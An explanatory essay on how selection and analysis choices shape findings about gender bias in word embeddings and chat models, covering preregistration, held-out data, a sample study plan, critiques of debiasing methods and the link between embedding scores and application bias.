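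On Vaccaro's form, researchers state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis. They must also declare that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher can lie on the form, but a false statement on a dated record is riskier than saying nothing. An honest answer lets readers discount the result for the earlier trials, but results the researcher has already searched still can't independently test the hypothesis. An independent test needs material that the researcher could not have searched.

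### New text, held-out words and a second team

The most direct remedy is to file the plan first, then train a new embedding on text that nobody has used to train one before. An ordinary desktop computer can be enough. For *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) trained GloVe on 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia with a four-core desktop. Each pass through the data took about 30 minutes, so their 100 passes would take about two days.

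Testing on new text protects against choices that happened to suit the quirks of one embedding, but less against patterns that all English text shares. Bolukbasi and colleagues' two embeddings ranked occupations similarly, so anyone who has searched one can largely predict the results from the other. Text from a different period or genre is a harder test than more of the same news.

An easier safeguard is to hold out some of the words. The researcher splits the list of occupations at random, explores one half, registers the analysis plan and then scores the other half. *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis* proposes a stricter form of this for medical and social data, in which the organisation that holds the data releases only part of it until the researcher has registered a working analysis script. Nobody can withhold part of a public embedding, but a colleague can draw up the second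 list of words and keep it from the researcher until the plan is registered.

This guards against cherry-picking the words, but not the scale. If the researcher chose woman–man over she–he because it made the first half of the occupations lean female, it will probably make the second half lean female too, since both halves use the same two vectors.

A second team can choose the scale and the word lists without seeing any scores. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) did part of this in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, which tested whether words such as "person" and "someone" lie closer to words for men than to words for women. Six coders who did not know the hypothesis rated the draft word lists and suggested additions. The researchers added every word that at least two coders had proposed, then seven more of their own to balance the gender lists.

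The average cosine was 0.017 higher with male words. Bailey and colleagues got similar results when they removed any single word, and again in three preregistered replications on a GloVe embedding. That embedding was already public, so the date on the plan cannot show that nobody had looked at the data beforehand. The blind coders and the leave-one-out check are stronger protection in this case.

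For an embedding study, the best combination is probably new text and a second team. New text prevents the researcher from privately searching for a favorable result beforehand, and a second team prevents the researcher from carrying over word lists that worked on an older embedding.

### Waiting for the next language model

Researchers who study chat models can also test on unseen material, because companies keep releasing new models. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers finalise their prompts and analysis on current models, register them with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards. The rule must be exact enough for an outsider to apply. It can name companies and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable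 answers.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The researchers assumed that humans wrote all of them, because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change what these people ate, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time, and according to the calorie records it did in 49 of the 100 pairs.

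An unscrupulous researcher would want many "AI" labels in the first task and many "second day" answers in the second. Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some configurations used a neutral prompt, some hinted at the desired answer or included worked examples, and others changed the randomness setting or put ten items in one prompt. They counted a manipulation as successful if at least 3% of the reviews were labelled AI, or if at least 53% of the answers favoured the second day. They then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released. The table gives some counts from their published results.

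| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold for a successful manipulation | 3% | 53% |
| Successful manipulations, out of all usable combinations of model and configuration | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Manipulations that failed on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| Usable models on which at least one configuration succeeded | 12 of 19 (63%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

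These figures include models released before and after Thomas and colleagues registered their own plan on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model after that date was Grok 4.20, released six days later. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on GPT 5.4, the model just before it, failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the result is compatible with a true blocking rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

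The thresholds matter for interpreting these rates. With 100 diary pairs, a result must reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. A result of 53% would not be significant, since coin tosses would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Only 2 of the 184 diary combinations reached 59%, both on a single model. Thomas and colleagues set the threshold low to detect shifts of about three points, and they report that blocking rates stayed high unless the threshold was very small. Still, many of the 44 diary manipulations were probably chance results, and testing them on new diaries might have revealed this just as well as testing them on a new model.

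The base rates support this. A diary configuration had a 24% chance of succeeding overall, and only a slightly higher chance, 27%, if it had succeeded on the previous model. Review manipulations that had succeeded on the previous model succeeded again 26% of the time, compared with a base rate of 12%, so some prompts do mislead one model after another. Four of the six manipulations that carried over put ten reviews in one prompt.

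The table's last row better shows what commitment achieves. A researcher free to try all 11 configurations would have found a successful one on 83% of the usable models in the diary task and 63% in the review task. A researcher who had to commit to a configuration that worked on the previous model would have succeeded about 27% and 26% of the time. Waiting for a new model without committing does not protect in this way, because five manipulations succeeded on Grok 4.20 itself.

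Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who registers the configuration that looks most likely to succeed. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of these attempts overall and at least half when they looked at one company's models at a time, though those counts are small. It also let real effects through. When they resampled the diaries so that the second day truly was lower more often, they detected the effect with the next model about as often as in a repeat test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

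The protocol suits studies of chat models better than studies of word embeddings, since new general-purpose embeddings rarely appear. Researchers studying embeddings can achieve the same thing by training them on new text.

### Artefacts that survive a commitment

These remedies guard against findings that depend on one embedding, word list or model, but not against an artefact built into the method. Suppose a researcher registers the prediction that "man is to doctor as woman is to X" will not return "doctor". Standard code excludes the input words from its answers, so the prediction will hold in every future embedding, whoever chooses the words.

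Registering a prediction in advance doesn't rule out apparent bias caused by word frequency. When Valentini and colleagues measured gender bias in embeddings trained on shuffled Wikipedia text, common words still leaned male in both word2vec and GloVe, and rare words leaned female in GloVe. A researcher who noticed that common words lean male in one embedding could register the same prediction for a new corpus and see it confirmed, even if the words in that corpus were in random order.

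They compared this with a measure that uses only counts, the logarithm of how often a word appears near female words relative to how often it appears near male words:

log [P(word | female words) / P(word | male words)]

If "nurse" fills 4 of every 10,000 places near female words and 1 of every 10,000 near male words, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The score stays the same if "he" becomes three times as common, as long as "nurse" keeps its share of the places near "he". In the shuffled text, this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, although its scores were slightly skewed towards male throughout. However, it misses indirect associations, such as those between two words that never occur together but have the same neighbours.

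The artefact may have contributed to Bailey and colleagues' result, since "people" and "someone" are common words. They argue that it didn't, because male words were not significantly more frequent than female words in their text. But a significance test on a short list can easily miss such a difference. In Valentini and colleagues' Wikipedia lists, the eight male words occur three times as often in total as the eight female words, yet a standard t-test on the sixteen counts gives a p-value of about 0.3. An embedding trained on a shuffled copy of the text could show whether the artefact contributed, but the preregistered replications can't, because the artefact would appear in them too.

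Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, makes the general point that preregistration makes p-hacking harder but does not make results less fragile. A preregistered plan therefore has to include the controls as well as the main test.

### A sample plan

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, advises that a preregistration should be short and state exactly how the researcher will run the key analyses. The plan below is for an invented study of gender and occupations.

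| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data collected so far | None. The text is a regional newspaper's archive for 2010–2025, about 400 million words. The publisher will release it after the filing date, and nobody has trained an embedding on it. |
| Prior knowledge | The team has read the main papers on gender and occupations in embeddings. While writing the code, it ran 43 queries on the Google News embedding. An attached file lists them all. |
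| Hypothesis | The larger the share of women in an occupation, the further its name leans towards female words. |
| Occupations | All one-word job titles in the national employment statistics that appear at least 200 times in the archive. A second team, which will see no scores, removes titles that reveal gender, such as "waitress", and titles with a more common second meaning. Expected number: 120. |
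| Measure | The average projection over nine of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten base pairs. The plan omits female–male, which is a poor measure of gender. |
| Training | GloVe with 300 numbers per word, a window of ten words, 100 passes and lower-case text. The team averages the scores from five runs. |
| Main analysis | The correlation between an occupation's score and its share of women, adjusted for word frequency. The team repeats this with 199 sets of nine decoy pairs, matched to the real pairs in frequency and cosine. |
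| Result that supports the hypothesis | A correlation of at least 0.3 that ranks among the top ten of the 200. |
| Result that counts against it | A 95% confidence interval entirely below 0.3. With 120 occupations, that means any correlation of about 0.12 or less. |
| Any other result | Inconclusive. |
| Positive control | At least 16 of 20 openly gendered words outside the base pairs, such as "aunt" and "uncle", must fall on the correct side. Otherwise the study supports no conclusion. |
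| Shuffled text | The team trains a second embedding on a shuffled copy of the archive. If the correlation there exceeds 0.18, the main result does not count as support. |
| Exclusions | Nobody removes a word after seeing its score. |
| Other versions | Nine base pairs separately, with projection and RIPA, and with singular and plural titles. The paper charts all 36 correlations. |
| Examples | The paper prints every occupation's score and offers no single analogy as evidence. |
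| Changes and publication | The plan becomes public after one year, with or without a paper. The paper lists every departure from it and labels all unplanned analyses as exploratory. |

The row for results that count against the hypothesis needs the most thought. The team sets 0.3 as the smallest correlation it considers meaningful, and treats the hypothesis as failed only if the data rule out a correlation that large or larger. Finding no significant correlation would not be enough, because a small study can miss a real one.

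The decoy pairs have the same frequency gaps as the real pairs, so they reproduce the frequency artefact. They also score the same occupations, so they show how high a correlation can get just because medical jobs or building jobs cluster together.

Support for this hypothesis would show that the newspaper's language reflects who does which job, not that its writers look down on anyone. Stating this limit in the plan beforehand makes it harder to claim more later.

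The team can also fix the random seeds, the numbers that start the training. *TypedCSIP* took its seeds from the registered plan's hash, a string of characters that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. This meant nobody could try several seeds and keep the best.

A plan can't prevent coding mistakes, such as the reversed query behind "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a preregistered study of speech transcription, therefore added an audit to confirm that its software had made the change it was testing. In the occupation study, a second person could plant a known association in a small artificial text and check that the script finds it with the correct sign.

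## Judging a published bias finding

Most published findings about bias in embeddings come from studies without a registered plan, so readers have to work out from the paper how the researchers arrived at the result. Six questions, in the order of the study, cover most of what matters.

### Six questions, in order

1. What did the researchers search? A full answer names the embedding and lists every query, including the dull ones. Without it, a striking example may be the first result or the best of hundreds, and it should barely change a reader's mind.
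2. What could the program have returned? The paper should give the formula, the banned words, the distance limit and the vocabulary. If it omits them, the absence of an answer such as "doctor" counts for nothing. With a public embedding, readers can often settle the matter by rerunning the query.
3. How many results did the researchers see? When a paper prints one word per query and no ranks, it is safest to assume that somebody read the top ten, since the reported words in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* often ranked below first, and to give the example about half the weight of a top answer.
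4. Who chose the words, and when? If the paper doesn't explain, the size of the effect is in doubt. For a single profession scored with a single base pair, the direction is in doubt too.
5. What did the researchers compare the result with? Without control words or a null model, a score can rank words against each other, but nobody can call it large or small.
6. Does the result hold on new words or new data? If nobody has checked, the finding is still a hypothesis, however small its p-value.

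A successful replication on new data can make up for not reporting the queries and the number of results read, because a chance result seldom recurs. If the replication also uses new words, it can make up for an unexplained word list. It can't make up for a method that blocks an answer or lacks a control, because the same fault affects every replication.

### Occupations and stereotypes

Findings that score a whole list do much better on these questions than selected analogies. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between occupations' she − he projections and crowd ratings. They asked ten workers whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral, and turned the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The two rankings share about a quarter of their variation (0.51² = 0.26).

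No setting in this test prevents an unwelcome result, and zero serves as the baseline because unrelated rankings would give a correlation near it. Related jobs cluster together, though, so chance correlations would vary more widely around zero than the number of occupations suggests. The pattern also holds on new data. The projections in Google News and GloVe had a correlation of 0.81, and Caliskan and colleagues found 0.88 for the same two embeddings using their own gender score.

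The choice of words is the weak point, since the ten base pairs give the same direction for only about a quarter of professions. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they could also have tested words other than occupations.

A less famous test in the same paper handles this problem better. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers to suggest words that capture gender stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football", and kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each sex. For each of the ten base pairs, they counted how many of these 100 words lay closer to the expected member of the pair. The worst pair, female–male, got 75% right, she–he got 89%, and the best, daughter–son, got 91%. Guessing would get about 50% right, and would reach 75% less than once in a million tries. Because the crowd chose the words and the paper reports every pair, the researchers had little room to steer the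 result. But the words that most people suggest are the most stereotyped ones, so the test shows only that strong stereotypes appear whichever pair is used. Whether a mild one appears may still depend on the pair.

### Occupations and employment

Caliskan and colleagues compared an embedding with the labour market instead of with opinions. They took 50 one-word occupations from United States employment statistics for 2015 and scored each against eight female and eight male words:

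s(w) = (mean cosine with the female words − mean cosine with the male words) / standard deviation of all sixteen cosines

In GloVe, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation. For 50 first names that both sexes use, it had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

An official source supplied the percentages, and a psychology study supplied the gender words. The rule about one-word titles only partly explains how the team arrived at 50 occupations. In their 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call the list the "50 most relevant occupations", but they don't define relevance in either version. The team also chose the formula. Like WEAT's effect size, it divides by a measure of spread, so a tiny but consistent margin can produce a score near the maximum.

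Two other teams ran similar comparisons with different words, formulas and data. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, averaged the vectors of the male words and the female words separately, then measured which average each occupation was closer to. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, took their gender words from a dictionary that psychologists use to analyse text.

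| Study | Embedding | Employment data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | GloVe, web pages | US 2015, 50 occupations | 0.90 |
| Garg and colleagues | Google News | US 2015, logarithm of women's share | 0.68 |
| Sutton and colleagues | GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | UK, 62 occupations | 0.57 |

The direction of the link holds up on new words, new text and another country's workforce, but its size does not. The correlation of 0.90, from 50 occupations, has a 95% margin of about 0.83 to 0.94, while the correlation of 0.57, from 62 occupations, has a margin of about 0.37 to 0.72. These margins don't overlap, so the gap comes more from differences in design than from luck. Sutton and colleagues give their figure as 53% in a later passage, which makes the gap slightly wider. Because 0.90 is the highest of the three correlations, quoting it alone as the strength of the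 link is selective.

Garg and colleagues report more than a correlation. Their fitted line passes through the origin, so occupations with about as many women as men have no measurable lean toward either gender. They also found a significant link between an occupation's score and its share of women in each of nine embeddings, trained on American texts from separate decades of the twentieth century. The scale barely changed, and in every decade a score of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation that was about 12% women.

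None of this shows whether the embedding reflects prejudice or just who does which job. Garg and colleagues tested that by adding Bolukbasi and colleagues' crowd ratings. Among occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings alone accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding's lean, and employment alone accounted for 41%. When they put both into one regression, only the ratings remained significant. They conclude that the embedding follows stereotypes more closely than it follows the workforce.

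That is probably right, but the comparison was a little uneven. A regression tends to give more weight to the predictor with less error, and employment in 2015 is only a rough stand-in for the jobs people held over the years when journalists wrote the articles. The 66% also corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, far above the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with ratings from the same project and the same embedding. The later team used a smaller set of occupations, a different kind of correlation, and whole lists of gender words instead of she–he. Any of these differences could have raised the figure.

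### What training adds to the text

If an embedding only repeats the associations in its text, the cause of any bias is in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether it does, using Wikipedia and skip-gram with negative sampling, a training method that word2vec offers. For each word, they calculated the RIPA the embedding would have if training reproduced the text's counts exactly. They compared this with the RIPA in the trained embedding, averaging over Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten base pairs. The table shows how far words lean, but not in which direction.

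| Words | Number | Average lean in the text | Average lean in the embedding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition ("queen") | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| Stereotyped ("nurse") | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Random common words ("speed") | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

Training left ordinary words about as gendered as they were in the text but made stereotyped words considerably more gendered. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to the way an embedding also pulls together words that share neighbours. "Nurse" moves towards "she" because the two words appear together and because they appear near many of the same words.

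The 200 random words are a proper control. They also guard against an error of scale, because the team had to approximate two constants in the calculation, and a bad approximation should have shifted the random words too. The stereotyped words are less satisfactory because they came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated from an embedding, and words picked because one embedding exaggerates their bias will tend to look exaggerated. The first embedding was trained on news and the second on Wikipedia, so accidents of a single training run should mostly cancel, but a quirk that word2vec shows on any text would remain. Words suggested by a crowd that had never seen an embedding would have been a cleaner test.

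A hand-picked word can also be very misleading here. The lean of "nurse" grew by 0.858, more than four times the average for its group. "Doctor" leaned slightly towards women in the text, and training made it more neutral.

### When selection hides bias

All these choices can also be used to make a system look fair. The best-documented case is Bolukbasi and colleagues' own method for removing gender bias. It deletes the component along the gender direction from every word it treats as neutral and adjusts pairs such as she and he so that they differ only along that direction. The main evidence that it worked was a drop in stereotyped she–he analogies from 19% to 6%.

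The arithmetic nearly guarantees such a drop. The procedure removes the gender component from every word it treats as neutral, so the difference between two such words is at right angles to she − he, and the pair's analogy score is exactly zero. The program lists only the pairs with the largest positive scores, so it can no longer return "nurse–surgeon" or any other pair of neutral words. Each of the nine stereotyped pairs that remained must contain a word that the method left alone because it classed that word as gendered. The second of the six questions applies here too, with the roles reversed, because the test could not return most of the evidence against the embedding.

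Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could remain in the distances between neutral words, but wrote that they had no reliable standard for measuring it and gave an example instead. Before the procedure, the five occupations that leaned most towards "softball" and away from "football" included "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Afterwards, those three were gone and the replacements included "infielder" and "major leaguer". One pair of sports and five words per list are weak evidence that the procedure worked, just as one analogy is weak evidence of bias.

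In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested this method and a second one, by Zhao and colleagues, which trains GloVe to collect gender information in the last number of each vector so that users can drop that number. From the embedding without debiasing, they took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that leaned most towards "she". They then used a standard algorithm to sort the same 1,000 words into two clusters by their debiased vectors, without giving it any gender labels. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. In a third, they checked whether, across the whole list of professions, a profession's original lean still predicted how many male-leaning neighbours it had.

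| Test | Bolukbasi method: before | After | Zhao method: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct guesses on 4,000 unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between professions' lean and their neighbours' | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Guessing would score about 50% in the first two tests, so most of the gender information was still there. A program that screens job applications could learn to use that information even if "nurse" were exactly as close to "he" as to "she".

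The clustering result also depends on selected words. The 1,000 words are the extremes of a vocabulary of about 26,000 for the first method and 48,000 for the second, and words at opposite ends of almost any meaningful direction also differ in topic. Fashion words and sports words, for example, would separate even after the gender direction was removed. A useful control would take the extremes of an unrelated direction, remove that direction and cluster again. Gonen and Goldberg didn't run one, so the 92.5% figure doesn't show whether gender is unusually hard to remove. The professions are better evidence because nobody chose them for being extreme, and there the correlation fell only modestly.

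Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three of Caliskan and colleagues' gender tests on the debiased embeddings. Two of those tests originally used words such as "she" and "brother", which the debiasing had already dealt with, so Gonen and Goldberg replaced them with men's and women's first names. All six p-values were below 0.05, although one was 0.047. Someone who wanted to show that the embeddings were fair could have kept the original words, cited Caliskan and colleagues as the source, and reported much less bias.

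Ethayarajh and colleagues object that counting newly generated analogies can't show whether the old ones are gone. They instead tracked individual analogies while applying the debiasing method to their Wikipedia embedding, using Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of gendered words to leave unchanged. Of the more strongly gendered stereotyped analogies, 80.0% remained, compared with only 16.5% of the legitimate ones, such as king and queen. They blame the list, which a classifier had extended to 6,449 entries, because it included "wolf cub" as a gendered term but omitted "godfather".

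The choice of word list can also make a debiasing method look more effective. Sutton and colleagues removed the direction between "himself" and "herself" from an embedding and measured how differently men's and women's names were associated with work and family. With the 16 names that Caliskan and colleagues had used, removing the direction reduced the gap by 37.5%. With a much longer list of baby names, the gap was small to begin with and fell by 66%. Sutton and colleagues reported both figures, but either one alone would have looked like a complete result.

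They also report that after the procedure, occupations' gender lean no longer correlated significantly with employment (0.178, p = 0.167). A margin of error is at least as important for a claim of fairness as for a claim of bias. With 62 occupations, this result is compatible with any correlation from about −0.07 to 0.41, so a moderate link may well remain.

### From embedding scores to a system's behaviour

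Most readers care about the software built on an embedding. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether a WEAT score predicts how such software behaves. They built coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate-speech detectors for English and Spanish tweets. They made versions of each embedding with different levels of bias, either by deleting stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences before training or by pushing word vectors together or apart afterwards. For each version, they recorded the WEAT effect size and the gap in the system's performance between groups.

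No relationship between bias measured in embeddings and bias in applications held across tasks and languages. The closest was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec, which disappeared with fastText. Results differed even between unaltered embeddings. On the same English tweets, detectors built on fastText had 10 points more precision for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while detectors built on word2vec had 4 points less. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to test applications directly.

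A later study, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024), found that the word lists explain part of this result. The coreference test is about jobs, such as physician and secretary, while the WEAT lists covered careers in general, mathematics, science and the arts. The study reran the comparison on 45 altered embeddings, using words from each system's test data, and added a racial comparison for hate speech.

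| Words in the WEAT score | System | Correlation with the performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and pronouns from the coreference test | Coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Caliskan and colleagues' lists | Coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Words from the hate-speech data | Hate-speech detection | −0.23 to 0.33 |
| Caliskan and colleagues' lists | Hate-speech detection | −0.25 to 0.24 |

For coreference, matching the words turned no correlation into a strong one. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the two rows differ in more than the score. Katô and Miyao also used the matching words, plus their close neighbours, to decide which associations to strengthen or weaken. In the first row, they therefore changed associations for the jobs used in the coreference test. In the second, they changed associations for words like "algebra" and "poetry", which may have left the system's handling of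 jobs much as it was. The strong correlation shows that altering an association changes the behaviour that depends on it. The experiment doesn't test whether WEAT could predict which of two independently trained embeddings will produce the fairer system.

For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't make a tweet hateful, so a detector depends on more than the position of single words. They calculated 96 correlations for hate speech, including those for a second embedding score, and only one had a p-value below 0.05 (a correlation of 0.33, p = 0.021). Chance alone would produce about five if the tests were independent. Someone who reported only the significant correlation could claim that embedding scores predict bias in hate-speech detection.

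These experiments used embeddings with one fixed vector per word, and Katô and Miyao caution that the results don't carry over directly to large language models. However, they cite a 2022 study of language models by Cao and colleagues, which also found that it matters whether the two measures concern the same bias.

Even where the correlation was strongest, a good WEAT score did not guarantee fair behaviour. When the matched WEAT score was zero, the coreference system still did better on stereotyped sentences than on counter-stereotyped ones. The gap was about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The system also learns from its own training text, which may contain stereotypes that the embedding lacks. Katô and Miyao therefore advise against using WEAT instead of testing the system itself.
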